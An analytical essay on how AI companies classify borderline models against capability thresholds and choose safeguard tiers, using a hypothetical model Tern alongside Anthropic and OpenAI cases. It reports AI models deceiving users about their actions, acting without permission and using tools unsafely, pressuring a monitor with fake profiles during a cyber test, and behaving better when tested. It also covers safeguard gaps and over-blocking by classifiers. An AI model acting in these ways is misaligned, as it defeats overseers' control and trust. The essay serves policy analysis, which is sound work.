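Larkfield can find out which problem it has by asking the people who disagree to describe a test result that would change their minds. They can name one if they lack evidence, but if they disagree about what the threshold means, they will classify the same imagined result differently.

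When evidence is missing, the model needs more trials, better elicitation and enough time, with adequate safeguards in place meanwhile. If the problem is unclear wording in the threshold, the remedy is a public ruling on what the phrase covers, which the company then applies to later models. Further testing wastes money when a model's status depends on wording, and it makes a policy choice look like a discovery. Ruling on a model that nobody has tested properly is guesswork. When a model has both problems, the wording should be settled first, because it determines which tests are worth running.

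OpenAI's Astra was hard to classify mostly because evidence was missing. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating, it had only a few days of internal results. It ran more tests, and 25 days later it had an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was harder to settle with more tests because the standard itself was subjective. In February 2026, Anthropic found that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

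### Claude Opus 4: the higher tier without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold when some of the evidence was missing. The threshold for known weapons, then called CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic designed to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Every earlier Claude model had run under the lighter ASL-2 protections.

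According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had found an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the threshold, but had noticed some improvement on harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work. It then decided to give its next, most advanced model the ASL-3 protections, whether or not it had established by then that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready early and expected the first version to need fixing. Before the launch, it paid outside hackers to attack the new classifiers while they guarded Sonnet 3.7.

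In tests, Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and came nowhere near the threshold. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 for Opus 4, but it did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. It was still evaluating Opus 4, and explained that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. It kept the right to return the model to ASL-2.

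Anthropic's one firm finding was that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. Its policy required this finding for any release under ASL-3, so after moving up a tier, the company still had to argue that the model fell below a threshold. It had been unable to complete that argument for the ASL-3 threshold, but the ASL-4 threshold was more distant and the evidence was stronger.

Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company, so doubt about Opus 4 seems to have been enough to make ASL-3 mandatory. Anthropic understated this requirement when it presented the decision to apply ASL-3 as voluntary, pointing out that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. The difference matters because a company is free to drop a safeguard it adopted voluntarily.

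Even the claim to have met the higher tier needed some defending, because the threshold covered four kinds of weapon and the new classifiers initially screened only for biological ones.

### OpenAI's decisions to treat models as High

OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse, run commands and use connected applications. According to the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the company's definition of High capability. It treated the model as High anyway and switched on the safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible". In August, OpenAI used nearly the same wording as the system card for its GPT-5 reasoning model.

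NTI's *Risky Business*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented the decision as a best practice for other developers. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent*, however, observed that the model performed about as well as earlier ones such as o3. If so, either the older models had also deserved the safeguards or OpenAI had become more cautious about the same level of ability. Both are defensible, but a reader who saw only the new rating would probably have assumed a jump in capability.

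The company has since applied the approach to cybersecurity:

| Date | Model | Level in question | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (reasoning model) | High, biology | The same |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Treated as High, because OpenAI could not rule it out |
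| August 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out |
| September 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Meets the threshold |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High, AI self-improvement | Meets the threshold |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | High, AI self-improvement | Does not reach the threshold |

OpenAI called the pass marks on its three cyber benchmarks for GPT-5.3-Codex "canary thresholds". The model passed all three, so OpenAI lost its main evidence that the model was below High, but it still had no proof that the model had reached High. A month later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company extended the High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time.

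OpenAI is similarly cautious when it scores tests. It counts refusals and deliberately limited answers as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model cannot stay below the threshold by declining to answer. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave such responses 30% of the time.

OpenAI later resolved the doubt about Astra. During the weeks of uncertainty, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) then stated plainly that Astra meets the Critical threshold, and the November findings were just as plain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in self-improvement instead of dodging the question. By then, OpenAI also described its models as meeting High in biology, having previously only treated them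 as High.

### Choosing what to do with a borderline model

Larkfield could follow OpenAI and treat Tern as above the threshold. This would bring every protection and duty that a formal finding would, without the wait for more trials. If Tern turns out to be less capable than feared, the protections will have burdened Larkfield and its customers unnecessarily.

Alternatively, Larkfield could treat Tern as under the line until someone shows otherwise. This is sensible when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. OpenAI came close to this approach in November 2025, when its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* placed that model below High in cybersecurity, though the company expected models to cross the line soon. But the developer does most of the testing, so under this default it benefits from not looking very hard. The first proof that Tern is over the line might also be an attack,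 and if a thief has copied the model by then, Larkfield can't take it back.

A middle band would set separate requirements for Tern. For example, Larkfield could require identity checks and monthly retests for any model that gains a foothold but takes over nothing. Anthropic created something similar for AI research. Its policy required a written case on the risks from misaligned models once a model crossed the threshold. It was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed it, so at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 the company promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that one. It published one for Opus 4.6. Models clearly above Opus 4.5 therefore got extra scrutiny even if they were below the threshold.

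A band replaces a single threshold with two edges, and people can argue about both. "Clearly exceeding" is as vague as most of the phrases it was meant to avoid. But a mistake at either edge matters less, because the safeguards change by a smaller step. Bands work better for abilities whose danger rises gradually than for those where one missing skill determines whether the model is dangerous.

Larkfield could also do what Anthropic did with Opus 4 and meet the higher tier's requirements without deciding whether they apply. This protects the public immediately, and the company does not have to make a claim it cannot support. But other promises may depend on that decision. A reader who commented on Obsolete's article about the dropped ASL-4 promise asked whether Anthropic had technically broken it, since the company had never determined that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold. A company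 can avoid this uncertainty by writing two rules into its policy: provisional use of the higher tier triggers every obligation that a finding that the model reached the threshold would, and the company must publish a decision by a fixed date.

Finally, Larkfield could hand the decision to an outsider. If evidence is missing, the outsider needs access and time to gather it, and may get little of either. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group received the model on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. An outsider on that schedule could run existing tests but would hardly have time to design new ones.

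Outsiders may be more useful on questions about what a threshold's wording means. Interpreting a phrase takes days of reading and argument rather than months of laboratory work, and an independent person has no reason to prefer the reading that suits the company. Companies have taken only small steps toward involving outsiders this way. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports, but the reviewers only comment on the company's decision.

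The best combination for Tern is probably to apply the higher tier now, set a date for the decision, and test the model on more networks in the meantime. If the dispute turns out to be about what "takeover" means, an outside ruling should replace the extra tests.

### What the heavier tier costs

Someone might object that this weighing is unnecessary, because if a company always chooses the heavier safeguards when in doubt, the worst outcome is some wasted effort.

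Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier fired, the system passed the request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In August it released a narrower classifier that cut these diversions by about 85%. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests had been triggering the safeguards until then, and that some sessions had stopped mid-task.

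The August change mainly helped people with everyday health questions, students and clinicians. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. These fields are hard to separate from weapons work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks dangerous work in these fields will also block a lot of valuable work. Anthropic had evidence that Fable 5 could significantly help an attacker, so it could weigh this loss against the protection the safeguards offered. On a model without that ability, the safeguards would have delayed vaccines without protecting anyone.

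Safeguards in other fields can also disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new cyber classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could interrupt defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security. Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, which it estimated affected about 0.03% of traffic, and at first did not tell the affected users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologized, made the limits visible and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

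Treating borderline models as above the threshold also weakens the warning that the threshold is supposed to give. Suppose a company has labeled every model High in biology for a year out of caution. When one of them can actually guide a novice in making a biological weapon, the label won't change, and governments and hospitals will have no new reason to prepare. The company is also under less pressure to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the result would no longer change the safeguards.

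Careful wording preserves part of the warning. OpenAI has generally distinguished between saying a model is "treated as High" and saying it "meets High", but few people outside the field will notice the difference. A company could separately report which safeguards it has applied and how likely it thinks the model is to have the ability.

### A rule for weighing the costs

Larkfield can compare these costs with the danger by using a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that Tern is over the line, *C* the added cost of the heavier tier, and *L* the loss that the heavier tier would prevent if Tern is over. With the heavier tier, Larkfield pays *C* for certain. With the lighter one, it expects an additional loss of *p* × *L*. The heavier tier is therefore the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or:

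*p* > *C*/*L*

The figures here are invented. If the heavier tier costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion, the cut-off is a 0.5% chance that Tern is above the line. Larkfield should then choose the heavier tier even if it is 99% sure that Tern is below the line.

| Added cost (*C*) | Loss prevented (*L*) | Use the heavier tier if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
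| $50 million | $10 billion | 0.5% |
| $50 million | $100 billion | 0.05% |
| $500 million | $10 billion | 5% |

*C* should include blocked research and interrupted work as well as the computing bill. *L* is the expected loss that the heavier tier prevents, and it is easy to overstate by using the full damage from the worst attack instead. If an attack would do $200 billion of damage and the heavier tier would cut its probability from 6% to 1%, *L* is 5% of $200 billion, or $10 billion.

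The rule also shows how much testing is enough. Suppose Larkfield's experts gave Tern a 20% chance of being over the line before the trials. Assume that a Tern over the line takes over one network in ten, and a Tern below it never succeeds. After 20 failures, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to about 2.9%:

(0.2 × 0.9²⁰) / (0.2 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.029

That is still nearly six times the cut-off of 0.5%. Failures on 29 networks would give Larkfield 95% confidence of catching such a model, but *p* would still be about 1.2%. Larkfield would need 38 straight failures to get *p* below 0.5%. A 95% standard reflects the stakes only if someone has worked out the possible consequences of the remaining doubt. Larkfield should run Tern under the heavier tier while it builds 18 more networks.

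The calculation depends on the initial 20%, which is a guess. Suppose Larkfield's experts, after seeing the failures, put *p* anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. The cut-off lies inside that range, so the rule can't settle the decision. If every estimate were above 0.5%, the disagreement would not matter. With a cut-off this low, a company that honestly "cannot rule out" the ability will usually have an estimate above it. This is a good argument for OpenAI's practice where the possible losses are very large.

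People will not agree on a dollar value for some losses, such as a pandemic that kills millions. If the loss *L* is treated as unlimited, any probability above zero justifies the heaviest safeguards on every model, even a spam filter. For these dangers, it is better to set a maximum acceptable probability directly, as nuclear regulators do for reactor accidents. Choosing that maximum is a public decision and should not be left to the company.

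The answer also depends on whose losses count. Larkfield bears much of *C*, but other people would bear most of *L*. If bankruptcy would limit Larkfield's own loss to $1 billion, its private cut-off is 5%, ten times the cut-off for society as a whole.

The rule does not work when everyone knows what Tern can do and disagrees only about what "takeover" means, because *p* is then no longer the probability that any fact about Tern is true. Larkfield can instead estimate how much harm Tern would do under the lighter tier. If that harm exceeds *C* and the heavier tier would prevent it, Tern should have the heavier tier, however "takeover" is defined.

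### A series of small steps

A company can handle each release reasonably and still go wrong over several releases. The ancient Greeks had a puzzle about this, the *sorites*, from their word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap. The version for AI models runs:

- The first release is below the threshold.
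- If one release is below the threshold, the next, which is only slightly stronger, is also below it.
- So every later release is below the threshold.

The second premise sounds right for any particular pair of models, but it cannot be true of the whole series if the last model is plainly dangerous. According to the supervaluationist account of vagueness, the premise is false because some release crosses the line wherever it is sensibly drawn, although which release that is depends on where the line is drawn.

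OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, from December 2025, placed that model below High in cybersecurity, as the company had placed its predecessor a month earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, although it only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional hacking challenges and scored just three percentage points higher on the test of consistency. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found the two models "materially similar" and called the High rating conservative. Someone who asked only whether the new model was much more dangerous than the old one would have kept the lighter safeguards.

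OpenAI avoided this because it compared both models against the same cutoffs, and only the newer one passed them all. Any fixed cutoff will eventually separate two models that are nearly alike, so three points can be enough to require new safeguards, small as that may seem. Without a fixed cutoff, the safeguards might never change.

Suppose a company's first model succeeds at 10% of attacks and each new model gains three percentage points, but the tests can detect only differences of more than five points. If the company upgrades its safeguards only when a model is detectably better than its predecessor, it never upgrades them, even when a model succeeds at 70% of attacks. If it upgrades them when a model is at least 20 points above the first one, it does so at the eighth model, which succeeds at 31%.

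The baseline for measuring uplift has to stay fixed. Otherwise, a company can make uplift look smaller by comparing its model with whatever is available that day, including last year's models. Each release then seems to add little because earlier releases have already raised the baseline. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections avoid this by targeting help beyond what is possible without large language models. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities and no distinct step up from earlier models. This is compatible with the model's High rating, which depends on how far models have advanced since the baseline, not on the latest step.

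A company might reply that the fixed comparison is unfair when criminals can already download an equally capable model from a rival. The rival model's availability may be a good reason to think that heavier safeguards would prevent less harm, so it belongs in the estimate of *L*. But it doesn't affect whether the company's own model has the ability, so it doesn't support a finding that the model is below the threshold.

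## Checking that the threshold tracks the danger and the lighter safeguards cover the rest

Suppose Larkfield builds the extra networks, Tern fails on every one, and the testers agree on what counts as a takeover. Then the finding that Tern is below the threshold is sound. Tern could still help criminals do serious damage, because the threshold is only a proxy for that damage and may be a poor one for some models.

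### Rules that cover too much or too little

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained how such mismatches arise in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). One of his examples is a restaurant with a "No dogs" rule. The owner wants to prevent disturbances, and a dog's presence is a rough sign of one. The rule is *over-inclusive* because it also keeps out a guide dog that would sleep under the table. It is *under-inclusive* because it allows a screeching parrot.

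Neither problem comes from vagueness, since everyone knows what a dog is. The owner could avoid both by changing the sign to "No disturbances", but then the waiters would have to judge each animal and customers would argue with them. Schauer's central point is that a rule restrains people only if they follow it even in some cases where it doesn't serve its purpose. If the waiters admit every dog that looks calm, the sign has no effect of its own.

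A simple test shows how well a capability threshold fits its purpose:

1. State the harm without mentioning the threshold or any evaluation.
2. Describe a model below the threshold that could still cause the harm.
3. Describe a model above the threshold that could not.
4. Ask how likely each model is to exist soon, and what each mistake would cost.

Larkfield wants to stop criminals from crippling companies through their networks. Tern may be dangerous even though it falls below the threshold, because a criminal could start from one of its footholds and do the rest by hand. METR has raised a similar concern about models that speed up AI research without fully automating it. A model above the threshold might also be harmless, for example if each network takeover required $10 million of computing, far more than professional hackers charge.

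Larkfield should worry more about Tern than about the expensive model, because Tern already exists and missing a danger is far worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard. Larkfield could lower the threshold to cover footholds or strengthen the lighter safeguards enough to deal with them.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Some laws use a much rougher stand-in, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model under California's law.

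A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. For most language models it is roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. With 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10²⁴, just under the European line of 10²⁵. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over the line, at 1.02 × 10²⁵, but the extra 2 trillion tokens are unlikely to turn a safe model into a dangerous one.

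A compute threshold is attractive because compute is easy to measure and hard to dispute. A regulator doesn't have to run dangerous biology tests or trust a company's elicitation, and a model cannot lower the figure by failing tests on purpose. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The threshold also exempts small firms, which could not afford to train a model that exceeds it.

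The link between computation and danger weakens as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a threefold improvement in algorithms each year to illustrate normal progress. At that rate, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ about two years later (log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1).

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August report, that the small model may have the large one's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Better tools and longer thinking time can also make a finished model more capable without adding to the training total. Conversely, the rule covers an outdated model whose developer used 10²⁵ operations to produce abilities that others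 can now produce with a tenth as many.

Under the European law, a developer may argue that its model above the threshold is an exception, and the European Commission may apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold or move the threshold itself. California's definition has no such exceptions, but a state department must recommend updates to it every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would keep the European figure and add a financial test, which developers would meet if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic thinks dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

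Compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers have to test their models, but a poor basis for concluding that a model needs only the lighter safeguards, because a compute threshold misses dangerous models trained with little compute.

### Anthropic's new wording for novel weapons

A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, but small differences in its wording can matter a lot. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), then three months old, "to better track the threat model of concern".

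| Element | February 2026 | May 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly" helps | Substitutes for scarce, world-leading specialists | Harder to cross |
| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team that lacks such a specialist | Depends on the team |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |
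| Comparison | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Later models can't make the uplift look smaller |

The new threshold changes the classification of two kinds of model. A model that greatly helps an expert team with an unprecedented weapon but cannot replace a specialist was above the old threshold and is below the new one. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, moves from below to above.

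The new threshold has probably moved some Anthropic models down, but it has moved none up, because the company has not found that any of them meets the new wording. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to the August Risk Report, Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers without meeting the new threshold. That is very close to the description in February's policy, and Mythos 5 would have met that policy's threshold unless its help stops short of weapons "far beyond" COVID-19.

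The revision therefore changed the threshold rather than clarifying it. Anthropic was fairly open about this, publishing both texts and giving a reason that concerns the danger. But it already had Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, when it made the change. Mowshowitz thought the evidence on Mythos 5 showed a good deal of uplift, and that Anthropic then "moved some goalposts" by stressing that the model's ideas and strategic judgment were weak.

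The old text needed work because nearly any strong model "significantly helps" a biologist who has papers to read and data to analyze. The threshold would soon have covered every leading model, including those that don't help an attacker overcome the real obstacles. Mowshowitz worries most about models that let people do what they otherwise could not do at all, which the new text captures fairly well. He also worries about a tenfold acceleration, but not especially about uplift of around 1.4 times, because AI will speed up almost all intellectual work.

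It is weaker on the others. A model that makes an expert team ten times faster doesn't replace anyone, so it can stay below the threshold. Mowshowitz finds it reasonable to treat expertise no longer being a barrier as the main scenario, but objects to looking only at that path. An attacker might be stuck on one or two technical problems that a single conversation could solve.

The new threshold also depends on scarce expertise being the main barrier to novel weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they count on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down, as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can learn demanding laboratory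 work, although making an explosive is very different from designing a new pathogen. If expertise holds back fewer attackers than Anthropic thinks, a model could be dangerous long before it can replace a specialist.

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds also leave a gap, because neither covers a well-resourced group that wants a known weapon. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presumes that AI makes little difference to such a group because the group could succeed without it. He replies that making the job much easier still matters.

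The revision may have had little immediate effect on safeguards. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reports that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both weapons thresholds with Mythos 5, although it found that the model had crossed only the lower one. This is a sensible way to handle a threshold that might be too narrow, and it makes the exact wording less important. The wording matters again if the company cites that finding to justify relaxing the measures.

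### What capability thresholds leave out

Better wording can't close every gap, because some dangers do not come from the listed abilities of a single model.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund found that the February rewrite also removed nuclear and radiological risks and the references to cyber operations. They suggest that the company may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, but note that it gave no explanation.

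Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, and events that summer made the omission look worse. The Office of Rep. Casar's *Oversight Letter to Anthropic Regarding Security Incidents* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents running on Mythos 5 attacked real people and organizations. One agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring it.

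The August Risk Report's three threat models cover misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026), a reader's guide to that report, points out that the list is not exhaustive. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to include, but thinks a company has to deal with them in practice.

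Records of actual misuse also show harm from models outside the top class. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and all but one, a case of distillation, involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Mythos. Anthropic thinks many commentators focus too much on AI that writes exploits, and sees a larger risk in attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer people, at every stage of an attack. A threshold that describes one very advanced skill will miss most of this risk.

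Attackers can also combine models. Suppose a free model called Plover cannot get into a well-defended network, but gains control of half the networks it starts inside. Tern gained a foothold in six of 20 networks. If the two success rates are independent, an attacker who uses both models would gain control of 15% of networks (0.3 × 0.5), although neither model alone gains control of any. Larkfield should therefore test Tern alongside the best models and tools that a criminal could get.

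Splitting the work also makes it harder to spot. Anthropic has warned that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If an attacker sends each part of a weapons project to a different company, no company sees enough to recognize the project.

Capability thresholds describe what a model *can* do, but some harm depends on what it *tends* to do. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and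 services even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI said it shelved its newest model because the model fell slightly short of the company's safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A capability rating is very unlikely to have caused this decision, since OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical capability level for cybersecurity. The newer model was held back because of its conduct.

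A company can add a separate requirement for conduct, as OpenAI did when it made an alignment test a condition for internal use of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's policy partly addresses the same concern, because its threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how much people rely on a model and what it can access. But tests of conduct are harder to trust than tests of ability, because a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

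### Whether the lighter safeguards are running

An argument that a model needs only the lighter safeguards because it falls below a threshold depends on those safeguards being adequate, a premise that often goes unstated. Even a threshold that fits the danger perfectly does not establish that they are adequate. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026, showed that a tier of safeguards can fail in a very basic way.

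Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers whom ASL-3 targets.

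A setting for internal use caused this by switching off both the blocking and the logging. Nobody could find the unblocked conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have gained access by getting hired at a vendor.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and another 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

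That is fairly reassuring, but staff read 92 transcripts and relied on Sonnet 5 for the rest, and it could have missed requests that looked like ordinary research. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right worry, and notes how long such mistakes last before anyone notices. If somebody claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found a route that had no classifiers.

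The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic first deployed the ASL-3 protections. For almost a year, every statement that a model ran under ASL-3 was therefore incomplete, even though the tier existed and the classifiers worked where Anthropic had turned them on. Even a strong safeguard does little to protect a route it doesn't cover. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests but runs on only 95% of traffic. About 6% of dangerous requests get through (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), most of them on the uncovered routes. An attacker who knows which routes are uncovered can avoid the classifier entirely.

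The Next Web reports a second incident, involving a different route, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

Larkfield can test its own lighter tier by answering four questions:

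1. *Does it run everywhere?* Larkfield should list every route to Tern, including those for staff, contractors and partners, and regularly send harmless test requests that the safeguards ought to block.
2. *Would somebody notice a failure?* Logging should not share a switch with the safeguard it records.
3. *Does it stop the people it targets?* Outside experts should attack it with the resources those people would have. Mowshowitz observes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods.
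4. *Does it cover what Tern can still do?* In Tern's case, the safeguards have to deal with footholds as well as takeovers.

The last two questions are hard to answer for a model just below Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programs. Yet its ASL-3 security does not aim to stop nation-states from stealing a model, which Mowshowitz considers unacceptable. These lighter safeguards are adequate against such a theft only if a state program would gain little from the model. The finding that the model can't replace a specialist partly supports this, but a state may already employ specialists and want the model to speed up their work.

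### The case for fixed thresholds

No capability test would have revealed the contractor gap, because it had nothing to do with what any model could do. It came out because Anthropic now assesses the whole risk from its models, including its safeguards and the likely attackers. The main dispute about frontier safety policies is whether such an assessment should replace fixed thresholds or only add to them.

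A fixed threshold is easier for outsiders to check than an overall judgment that risk is "low", which gives them much less to test. If a policy requires a particular safeguard for models with a particular ability, outsiders can show a breach by establishing only that the model has the ability and that the safeguard is missing.

Fixed thresholds are also harder to explain away. Mowshowitz wants companies to honor a threshold even when they think a crossing "should not count", because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. Schauer makes the same point with the waiters and the calm dogs. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since a rule that nobody could loosen would have to start out weak. But he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

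He no longer expects companies to meet it. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he predicts that Anthropic or any other leading company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks their release decisions have been good so far, which makes his complaint about the lost commitment more credible.

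### The case for assessing the whole risk

Anthropic gave two main reasons for moving away from strict levels in version 3.0 of its policy. The first was competition. The earlier policy promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other companies did, but Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. The second reason was that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a future threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Anthropic therefore wants developers to make a strong argument for safety, though it admits that they may disagree about what counts as one.

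The competition argument explains why Anthropic promises less unilaterally. It doesn't show that thresholds are a bad tool, because a company could keep precise thresholds and attach only the safeguards it can adopt without falling behind competitors.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a stronger case from experience in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He credits the old policy's fixed goal with getting many teams with other priorities to cooperate on protecting models against jailbreaks, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The results in security were mixed. The company put a lot of effort into a few measures against theft of its models, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped more generally. A rigid commitment helps when its drafters predicted the future correctly, but otherwise people may follow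 its wording and lose sight of its purpose.

Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Claude Opus 4 was in this zone when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for it. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to protect people and late enough to persuade governments to act.

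This is a good objection to expecting a worldwide response when a model crosses a threshold. It is a weaker objection to using a threshold to choose safeguards, since Anthropic did that with ASL-3 while the evidence was unclear, and Karnofsky counts the protection against jailbreaks as a partial success.

The most damaging argument concerns Anthropic's incentives under its old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced the company to adopt extremely expensive security or to pause. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that this gave it a reason not to declare a crossing, which could mislead everyone about the risk. Karnofsky likewise thought the policy put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments.

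Readers of a below-threshold finding should take this seriously, because it is an admission about how such findings are reached. But risk assessments don't remove the pressure, since a company that wants to release a model has a reason to write "low" in a report, just as it has a reason to write "not crossed" in a system card. Attaching smaller consequences to the finding reduces the temptation, and having someone outside the company make it reduces the temptation further.

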